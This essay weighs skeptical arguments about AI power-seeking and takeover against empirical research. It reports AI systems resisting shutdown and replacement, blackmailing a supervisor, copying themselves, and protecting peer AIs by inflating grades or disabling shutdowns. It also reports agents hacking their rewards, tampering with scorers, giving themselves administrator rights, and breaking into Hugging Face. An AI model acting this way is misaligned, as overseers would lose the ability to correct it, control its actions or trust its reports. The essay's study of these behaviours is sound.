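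One agent's power does not always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that any one of them could get a different topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and will not give way.

### From some power to all of it

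Thorstad separates three claims, the strongest of which is that machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The case for catastrophe depends on this claim, because a mere tendency to seek power would not be enough. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it.

He first considers the informal argument that machines will seek power because their goals will not match ours. He agrees that some mismatch is very likely. But a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a mismatched goal and threaten no one. The argument works only if the machine hardly minds people losing control of their future, or wants something else enough to outweigh that loss.

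Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about their people.

Thorstad used the language model GPT-4o to show that a badly worded instruction need not have a monstrous result. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a system's goals include more than its instructions. But it is much weaker evidence of what the system would do in the middle of a long task, where nobody might describe the atrocity to it first.

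Thorstad then objects that Turner's theorem is about avoiding shutdown. A machine that was already trying to disempower humanity would no doubt resist being switched off, but this does not show that machines would try to disempower humanity. Thorstad also objects that power in Turner's sense does not have to be sinister, since an agent could want it in order to save the whales. In one of Turner and colleagues' own examples, a robot in a room with a vase tends not to break the vase at once because that would reduce its options.

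Another objection is that an engineer could use the same counting argument to make a machine harmless. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with a region called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move between many harmless states, in which it might, for example, count sheep. Suppose nine such states replace shutdown in the four-outcome case. If the machine values the resulting twelve outcomes independently, one of the nine harmless states is best with probability 9/12. Three quarters of machines would then choose Dreamland, the same share that had avoided shutdown before.

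If the counting argument is right, the danger is easy to remove. Anyone who replies that a clever machine would see all the sheep-counting as much the same is admitting that how the machine values outcomes matters, as well as how many there are.

Thorstad's third objection is that counting permutations of an agent's values doesn't show how the agent is likely to behave. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If you swapped the values he gives these two outcomes, he would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more permutations on which he commits a crime. These permutations don't make him any more likely to commit one, because he did not get his values by a random draw. He thinks a superintelligent machine with decent training and some capacity for moral learning would not get its values that way either.

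An opponent can answer the point about Dreamland by arguing that a machine that wants to deliver coffee would still have reason to avoid the place. However many states Dreamland has, none of them contains a delivered coffee, so the machine values them all at zero. This answer works only for a machine whose goal concerns the outside world, so it needs the same qualification as the reply to Gallow.

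The answer to the old lady is stronger. Moral learning might teach a machine what is right without making it care, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Thorstad is right that machines will not get their values at random, but a nonrandom process can still reliably produce the wrong result.

### What the skeptics gain

These papers give the skeptics a better defence than the one Pinker and LeCun usually offer. Gallow and Thorstad dispute the step from goals to means, which is where the skeptics' argument had a gap. They do not need to deny the orthogonality thesis, which Gallow takes as his starting point, or make any claims about alpha males or the survival instinct.

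However, these papers do not establish the skeptics' conclusion that a takeover is very unlikely. As Tarsney observes, Gallow and Thorstad mainly show that the arguments for convergent power-seeking lack support, and do not claim to have a comprehensive argument against it. A takeover could still be likely even if those arguments fail.

To get from "unproven" to "very unlikely", a skeptic has to say something about the goals that machines will actually have. The four-outcome case shows how much this matters. Suppose training succeeds for a share q of machines, so that shutdown is the best outcome for them whenever people ask for it, and the rest end up with random goals. The share for which staying on is best is then

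(1 − q) × 3/4

This is the familiar 75% if q is 0, but only 0.75% if q is 99%, in which case the theorem hardly matters. But the failures may not be random. If companies train machines to finish long tasks, which they can do only while running, nearly all of the failures might give machines a reason to stay on. The failures might also be mild, such as slightly too much enthusiasm for green tea.

Neither Turner's theorem nor the claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate determines q. Even if q were 99%, about 7,500 of a million machines in use would do best by staying switched on, although some of them might have only minor goals.

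## Whether self-protection requires natural selection

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador trace the survival instinct to evolution, so they expect machines to lack it, even if many possible goals would favour staying switched on. This is a claim about how real machines turn out, so researchers can check it against existing language models.

### The gap in the logic

Even if natural selection gave animals their survival instinct, a machine could get one from somewhere else. Overlooking this is called denying the antecedent, the mistake of accepting "if A, then B" and concluding that B is false because A is false. Turner noticed the gap in his review of the 2019 exchange, but he called it affirming the consequent, which is the mistake of inferring A from B.

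LeCun and Zador may have meant something more modest. If natural selection is the only source of a survival instinct that anyone knows of, then we shouldn't expect one in a machine that never evolved. That is reasonable as long as no other source exists. Suppose instead that three other things could each make a machine protect itself, and that each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is then

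1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

This calculation does not include natural selection, so its absence cannot lower the result. The percentages are invented, but self-protection in AI could come from the rewards and examples that developers use in training, the human writing that language models learn from, or competition between developers.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defends the premise with more care. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it signals that warn of danger early. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before poison can kill it. A language model has no body to maintain. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so the paper concludes that it has no drive of its own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

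That plausibly explains why a model would not cling to life as an animal does. But according to the paper, language models also absorb human values from their training text. Evolved beings wrote that text, and most of them did not want to die, so a model could acquire some of their concern for survival from it.

### Elephants, testosterone and leaders

To support their argument, LeCun and Zador write that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and frequently fight, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and although males occasionally fight over females, the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador base their claim that dominance-seeking is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence partly on these observations, but they give no figures for the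 difference.

Even if they are right about all this, the examples are about dominance, so they don't test the premise, which is about survival. A female elephant who dominates nobody will still run from a fire. She is also a counterexample to the idea that a survival instinct leads to an impulse to dominate.

Male elephants presumably have much the same intelligence as females, but they gain more by winning fights. The skeptics' opponents expect machines to behave similarly, seeking control where it benefits them. Natural selection took many generations to fit the elephants' behaviour to what they could gain, whereas a machine might do this by planning.

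Machines have no hormones, so a link between testosterone and dominance-seeking would be reassuring only if nothing else could cause dominance-seeking. A correlation among animals cannot establish that, just as the fact that every animal that flies under its own power uses muscles does not show that aeroplanes need them.

Their remark that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest could be true even if intelligence made people *more* likely to seek it. A town of 10,000 adults might have 100 who are brilliant. If 5% of them and 1% of everyone else run for office, only 5 of the 104 candidates will be brilliant, even though brilliant people are five times as likely to run. To find out whether ambition rises with intelligence, you would have to compare the share of brilliant people who seek power with the share of other people who do.

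### Rewards and examples in training

After a language model learns to predict text in pretraining, developers train it further with sample answers and rewards, some of them for finishing tasks. A model rewarded only for finishing tasks might develop a habit of working around interruptions, including shutdowns, even if nobody intended it.

Training on sample answers can also instil self-protection. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on answers that treated a model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, the model explained that it was not biologically alive but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 scenarios, including shutdown, replacement and lockout. The models showed the strongest self-preservation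 after training on answers that gave the model a personal stake. The experiment produced self-protection without natural selection, but it does not show how often the behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers were trying to produce it.

A better-known case did arise by accident. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Other companies' models sometimes behaved just as badly in such tests.

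*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) considers whether the company's training had unintentionally encouraged such behaviour, but attributes it instead to a gap in that training. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so when the model had to act on its own using software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Part of the evidence is that harmful behaviour became less common during the reward stage, when it should have become more common if the rewards were responsible. For this family of models, at least, rewards do not seem to have been the main source of self-protection.

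### Learning from human writing

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about admirable AIs also reduced harmful behaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment that combined such stories with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

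Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They then gave each version thousands of questions that offered a choice between an acceptable answer and a harmful action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would be useful for many goals. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action.

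| Training text | Questions on topics that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked answers at random would choose the harmful action 50% of the time, so the 45% in the first row does not show that ordinary text gives a model a leaning towards self-preservation. The documents about bad AI had only a small effect, and none on the other questions. After further training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The documents about good AI had a large effect, which persisted through the later stages of training. When both models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained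 on these documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

Imitation therefore influences how models act when their own operation is at stake. This is somewhat reassuring for the skeptics, because developers can add better examples for models to imitate. But LeCun's assurance that nobody will hardwire a bad desire into a machine does not address this influence, because the blackmail occurred without anyone hardwiring it.

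### Competition between developers

The skeptics' third premise, that AI systems did not go through natural selection, may also become less true. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires a body or genes. The paper argues that AI meets them, because many developers make many different systems and competition determines which features become common.

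*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that this competition will favour selfish systems. Selfish AIs would be more likely to take control from humans, which would allow more selfish behaviour. According to the paper, people could prevent this, but only with coordination on an unprecedented scale.

AI development seems to meet Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely. Companies reuse what worked in one model when they build the next, and they run more copies of the models that sell. But selection favours whatever the selectors reward. Breeders turned wolves into obedient dogs, and customers who want obedient assistants might have a similar effect on AI. Competition would be more likely to favour self-protection if models that resisted replacement stayed in service longer and nobody noticed why. It would be more likely still to do so if AI systems copied themselves without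 human approval, which is the case Hawkins feared.

### Tests of shutdown

Researchers have also tested whether models will protect themselves without being told to. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours that could make AI hard to control. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the behaviour but has significant weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and none of the studies was rated highly for how well its results would carry over to real use.

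The best-known tests of whether AI models resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

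Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its resistance to 2%. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade varied the position of the instruction as well as the wording, which may explain the difference.

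Thorstad is cautious about these results because the task involved no significant harm, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, and one study of one task cannot support a broad conclusion.

### Ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation: the models were expected both to finish a task and to accept being shut down, and nobody had made it clear which mattered more. DeepMind's researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions of a similar test.

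| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Partway through, that the next request would shut it down | 7% |
| In advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing a shutdown took priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

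The researchers counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, so the 93% failure rate in the first row includes episodes in which Gemini merely tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Their clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 episodes each. Gemini often seemed to treat the shutdown message as a possible trick. In the second version, 89% of its failures to comply included doubts about whether the message was part of the real challenge.

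DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models' behaviour was too sensitive to wording for the test to reveal much about a survival drive. They did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, and they still saw a risk of accidents when models misread instructions. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small one-week replication, also leans towards a mundane explanation and proposes testing whether resistance returns when the stakes are higher.

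A model that never resists shutdown in 1,000 test episodes may still resist on rare occasions. If its true rate of resistance were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 episodes (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model with a 0.3% rate would resist about 3,000 of every million shutdowns.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, one critic argues that ambiguity does not explain the models' behaviour. He thinks they recognised that staying on would help them finish the task, as instrumental convergence predicts, but gave more weight to explicit instructions when they had them. He expects the incentive to stay on to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubts that anyone can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the results show at most a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown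 because shutdown would stop it from finishing a particular task. In his view, they are not evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

LeCun said that the coffee robot's motive to protect itself ends when the coffee arrives, and the last row of DeepMind's table supports this. Gemini accepted shutdown every time once its task was over, so the skeptics have good reason to deny that it has anything like an animal's survival instinct. But o3 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in most of Palisade's original episodes, and on DeepMind's explanation, a task and an unclear instruction were enough to cause this without such an instinct.

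### Replacement and role-play

Other tests threaten a model with replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes one from late 2024. The testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it find messages saying that another AI would soon replace it. In about 2% of the tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. This result shows that a model could attempt this, but not that it normally would.

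A strong goal may matter a great deal to whether a model protects itself. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on earlier findings that models used blackmail and other secret means to resist shutdown. The researchers found that this behavior stemmed largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, which businesses almost never use in their own prompts, the risk dropped to almost nothing.

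Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to measure self-preservation without a dramatic story. They gave a model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether the better one should replace the other. The model answered once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement. They counted it as self-preservation if the model, given the same scores both times, recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

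Of the 23 models they tested on 1,000 such scenarios, 13 reversed themselves in this way more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models often invented drawbacks to switching in the first role, then dismissed them in the second. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which made either choice easier to defend.

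Role-play could explain much of this. A lawyer will argue for whichever side hires her, and a model speaking as the old system may likewise argue against being replaced without caring what happens to it. To check for indecision, Migliarini and colleagues also had models compare the systems as a neutral outsider. Models speaking as the replacement usually made the same choices as the outsider, so the inconsistency came mainly from models resisting replacement when they spoke as the old system. That rules out random error, but not a tendency to argue for an assigned side.

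Instructions also had a large effect here. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, to accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering went from 33.2% to 3.2%. Telling the reasoning version that it was being evaluated also lowered its rate, to 19.7%, so some of its good behaviour may depend on detecting a test.

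A low score doesn't always show good judgment, either. In a further test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with worse scores.

### Protecting other systems

Some models go further to protect another AI than to protect themselves. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave models office tasks, such as grading another AI's work, that would lead to the other AI's shutdown. They told each model about its past dealings with the other AI but never asked it to protect that AI. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI anyway, for example by inflating its grades or disabling the shutdown.

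Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when no other AI was present, but in 31% when one was. The prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, so DeepMind's explanation for the earlier tests does not obviously apply. The researchers do not know the cause, but they suggest role-play, patterns in the training text, or an overly broad idea of harm from safety training. They do not rule out a genuine motive to preserve AIs.

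*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern in most scenarios but could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in that test protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI.

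This makes a survival instinct, or loyalty among machines, an unlikely explanation. The models behaved more like a manager who gives a struggling colleague a generous review, a behavior they could have learned from human writing. The replication did not identify the mechanism. Nobody gave the models the goal of protecting a colleague, but in some trials they did so by disabling a shutdown that people had planned.

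## Who sets the goals, and how well

Much of the skeptics' optimism rests on LeCun and Zador's assumption that AI will serve "whatever goals we set for it". The orthogonality thesis does not support that assumption, because a machine that could have almost any goal could have one that nobody chose.

The support has to come from engineering instead. Let q be the chance that a system's goals are acceptable when people start using it, and let r be the chance that people notice and correct bad goals before those goals cause a disaster. The chance of a disaster from bad goals is then no more than

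(1 − q) × (1 − r)

If q is 90%, that comes to 0.1% when r is 99% and 5% when r is 50%. LeCun's case depends mostly on r. He agreed in 2019 that good objectives are hard to design and that designers will make mistakes, as they did with early jetliners that lost their wings, but he expects people to fix the mistakes.

### Safeguard terms

A safeguard term is a part of the objective function that penalises harmful behaviour. In the exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that a few simple terms of this kind would easily prevent the behaviour that worried Russell. For the coffee robot, the objective might become

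score = coffees delivered − 1,000 × people injured

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that this is true but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

This objective gives the robot a strong reason not to run anybody over, but no reason to spare the carpet, because the carpet is not in the formula. The designers can add terms for the carpet and anything else they think of, but each term protects only against the harm it covers, whereas a brake stops a car whatever the danger is. The robot's closest equivalent to a brake is its off switch, which it has a reason to disable unless the penalty for doing so is large enough.

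Two other participants in the thread disagreed about how hard it would be to complete the list. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, sided with LeCun in asking why anyone would build a coffee robot without teaching it that coffee is not worth a human life. She was more optimistic than Russell, but she still called giving machines our values a research challenge. Richard Mallah thought there were too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies would be under pressure to sell their systems before the list was good enough.

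Russell replied to Rossi that people build machines with the wrong values all the time. One of his examples was photo-labelling software trained to minimise the total number of errors, an objective that counts every error as equally bad. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and his friend as gorillas, a mistake far worse than confusing two breeds of dog. The engineers presumably knew that some mistakes are worse than others, but their objective did not account for this.

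He also borrowed the economists' idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. He applies it to the things that an objective leaves out and that a system damages while pursuing it. Governments can measure pollution and tax it, so they can add the missing term to the objective. It is much harder to measure how far a system has manipulated what people want or believe, and a designer cannot penalise manipulation that nobody knows how to measure.

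### Facebook's click-through objective

LeCun, who worked at Facebook at the time, raised the company himself as an example of people correcting an objective. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs (the number of times users click on what they see) several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the exchange. It had also, he said, acted against clickbait and given more weight to posts that friends shared.

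Russell said this supported his point. Facebook had put the objective into a system that was not especially intelligent but was extremely powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and had then dropped the objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun had said that only stupid people would put a bad objective into a very powerful machine, and his own company had done so. Russell added that the system was presumably still maximising some fixed objective, inside a corporation that maximises profit.

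LeCun found the story unremarkable. Governments and businesses shape behaviour with contracts, penalties and laws that stand in for what they really want, and they revise these rules when side effects appear. He suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of a set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable and people must change them when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify.

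This is a fair statement of the disagreement, and the Facebook case gives evidence for both sides. It counts against a high q, since capable, well-resourced engineers chose a bad objective for a system used by billions, but in favour of a high r, since they later replaced that objective. However, the ranking system did not resist the change. It only sorted posts, and it had no information about the engineers or their plan to change its objective.

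### Correcting a system that gains by staying as it is

Suppose a later system chooses posts for the same purpose but can also plan ahead and understand its situation. It values only clicks, and it expects 100 a day for the next 10 days. It then learns that the engineers mean to give it a healthier objective, under which it would collect only 60 a day. Judged by its present objective, the change would cost

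(100 − 60) × 10 = 400 clicks

The system therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, for example by making its posts look healthier than they are when the engineers check. Philosophers dispute whether rationality in general requires an agent to preserve its goals, but this system's reason does not depend on the answer. It compares futures by counting clicks, and there would be more clicks without the correction.

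The designers could try to cancel the motive by crediting the system with extra clicks when they change it. But the system is indifferent to the change only if the credit is exactly 400, and the right figure varies from day to day. If the credit is 300, the system still gains 100 by preventing the change. If it is 500, the system gains 100 by bringing the change about, so it has a reason to behave badly enough that the engineers step in. Russell's robot, which is uncertain about its objective, avoids this difficulty as long as it stays uncertain, because it treats a correction as information about what it should be doing.

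LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people. Parents and governments cannot directly change what a person wants, so they rely on education and on laws that give people an incentive to behave well. Engineers can rewrite a machine's objective and physically modify its firmware, the basic software built into a device. This gives them an advantage over legislatures, provided the machine has not already acted to keep them out.

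LeCun's comparison with law is less reassuring than he intended. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If the gain is $10 million, the fine is $50 million and the chance of being caught is 30%, the expected penalty is $15 million and the fine deters the company. A company clever enough to cut the chance to 10% faces an expected penalty of $5 million, so on average it profits by breaking the law. Bengio similarly argued in the 2019 thread that smarter agents find it easier to exploit the gap between a rule and its purpose, and that when powerful agents do so, they cause more damage and leave society less warning and less time to react. LeCun conceded that laws sometimes fail to restrain companies and governments, which he considered a more immediate threat to human existence than AI.

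Bengio also suggested that future AI systems might outwit people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. One program in the network produces fake images while the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Bengio objected that such discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the image-maker ends up producing only one kind of image that fools it. LeCun's proposal also leaves open who would set the goals of the supervising system.

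Neither of them had evidence about machines that resist correction, because no such machines existed in 2019. LeCun said that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous system, they were arguing about the sex of angels.

### A fixed cost and a trainable one

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a machine that predicts the consequences of various plans and chooses the one with the lowest total cost, which is the sum of a fixed cost and a trainable one. He had said in 2019 that an autonomous system would need a trainable part in its objective so that its handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting its code.

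LeCun has kept to the main idea since. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed the ability to plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective" among the requirements for advanced machine intelligence, and he also wanted such systems to be controllable. The Language Log blog post *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a similar list he gave in Paris in February 2025. In his conversation with Manyika, he explains that the machine plans using a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. People specify the state they want, and the machine searches for a sequence of actions that leads there.

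The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the design does not specify the costs. It describes how a machine would minimise a given cost, but not which cost would make the machine safe.

For example, an office robot might have to deliver coffee to the end of a crowded corridor. Its fixed cost is the delay in minutes, and its trainable cost comes from its handlers, who have scolded it for pushing past people.

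| Plan | Fixed cost | Trainable cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the corridor to clear | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Push through the crowd | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Take the back stairs and leave the fire door propped open | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The trainable cost keeps the robot from pushing through the crowd. But the robot now props open the fire door, because nobody has ever scolded it for that. Its handlers can correct this the next day, and LeCun would say the design is supposed to work this way. They can correct it because the mistake was small and somebody saw it.

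A more capable planner also puts more strain on the costs, because it considers more plans. Suppose the costs misjudge one plan in 1,000 so badly that the machine would choose that harmful plan over any good one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a search comes across at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of plans the machine considers.

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a badly misjudged plan |
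|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

For the chance to stay at 1% with 10,000 plans, the costs could give the wrong score to only about one plan in a million. So even if intelligence and goals are fully independent, a more intelligent machine needs a more accurate objective than its predecessor did.

Manyika came close to Byrnes's objection in the 2026 conversation when he pointed out that a search presupposes an objective function, and that scientists who are exploring may not know what theirs is. LeCun answered that a machine could be curious, by seeking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. He compared this to eight-month-old babies in high chairs, who repeatedly throw their toys on the floor to learn about gravity. Curiosity gives a machine something to aim at when nobody has specified a target, but it doesn't determine which actions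 the machine should avoid.

### Goals that come out of training

Today's language models do not follow LeCun's design. Whatever goals they have come from training, not from an objective that someone writes down and gives to a planner. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the objective in a user's prompt with the policy that is actually running, which training selected because it scored well with graders.

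This process can go wrong in two ways. One is a *misspecified reward*, where the system pursues the reward it is given, but that reward favors something other than what the designers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an old example from a boat-racing video game, in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. If finishing earns 100 points once and circling earns 5 points per second, 20 seconds of circling earns as much as finishing.

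A goal *generalises wrongly* when the reward is fine in training, but the system learns something that only happens to match what the designers want there and acts on it in other situations. A similar case also comes from OpenAI, which trains its models to work with other copies of themselves through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised ways to contact each other. OpenAI believes this began because they had generalised from training in which collaboration led to higher reward. The developers wanted the models to collaborate when told they could, but some learned to collaborate whenever possible.

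Each of the two problems can make the other worse. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, further training then reinforced the improvised contact. The report also describes an agent that OpenAI asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which made it more likely to do something similar again. Another agent had to publish a post whose time stamp showed a particular minute, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent met the requirement exactly and received its reward, but it did so by giving itself administrator rights on the machine and changing the time, which nobody would have approved.

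LeCun's remedy of changing the objective works well for the boat, because the designers can reward it only for finishing and can check the new rule by reading it. The remedy is harder to apply to a goal that has generalised wrongly, because the written reward may already look correct. Developers cannot open a language model, find the faulty goal and replace it. They have to notice the bad behaviour, guess what the model has learned, retrain it and test whether the behaviour has gone. Anthropic's success in reducing blackmail shows that this can work, though some blackmail remained in its larger experiment.

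LeCun can fairly reply that he never recommended building autonomous machines this way. In his design, a person could at least read the fixed part of the objective, so wrong generalisation would be less of a problem there. The trainable part would still have to learn from examples.

### AI without goals

In 2026, Bengio proposed building AI without goals, and LeCun defended explicit objectives. The two proposals address different dangers. A system without goals would have no use for control, so neither the coffee calculation nor Turner's theorem would apply to it. If the system only answered questions and left actions to people, Russell's warning that a machine without an objective might as well act at random would also matter little. For example, an engineer could ask how likely a bridge is to collapse and then decide whether to build it.

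But somebody could easily give a goal to a system built without one. A short program could query the system for the action that would make the most money, carry it out, and repeat. The combination would behave like an agent with a goal, even though the system itself had none. Training might also fail to produce a system without goals, since developers did not intend the goals that current models seem to have.

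People can read an explicit objective, argue about it and change it, but nothing guarantees that it is the right one, which was Byrnes's complaint. The choice between explicit objectives and goal-free systems depends partly on how much people want machines to do on their own. Companies already sell agents that carry out long tasks, and goal-free systems would have to compete with them.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

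These arguments can be compared with what real systems did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep them under control, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

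In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called the flag, as proof. The agents were meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be done in the permitted way. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags by cheating. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it, so they tried to learn how to fool or tamper with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack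 on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly a search for information about how the scorer worked, rather than an attempt to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that finding this information was the most common reason agents gave for joining.

OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions to their tasks. Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test, and neither attributes a desire to dominate to them. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and some agents gained nothing by continuing to attack Hugging Face days after they had found an answer that would have passed.

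The evidence about motives has limits. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught it making mistakes and worried that it described the attackers too charitably. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour.

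### Exactly what they were asked to do

LeCun told Fortune that the agents in this and similar incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He considered the incidents totally preventable.

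If "asked" refers to the instructions, the remark is wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness, and a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

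LeCun may have meant that the agents were trying to pass a test because OpenAI had asked them to. That fits most of the evidence, but some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Nobody had asked them to do this. It looks more like the habit of collaboration that OpenAI thinks its models had generalised from training.

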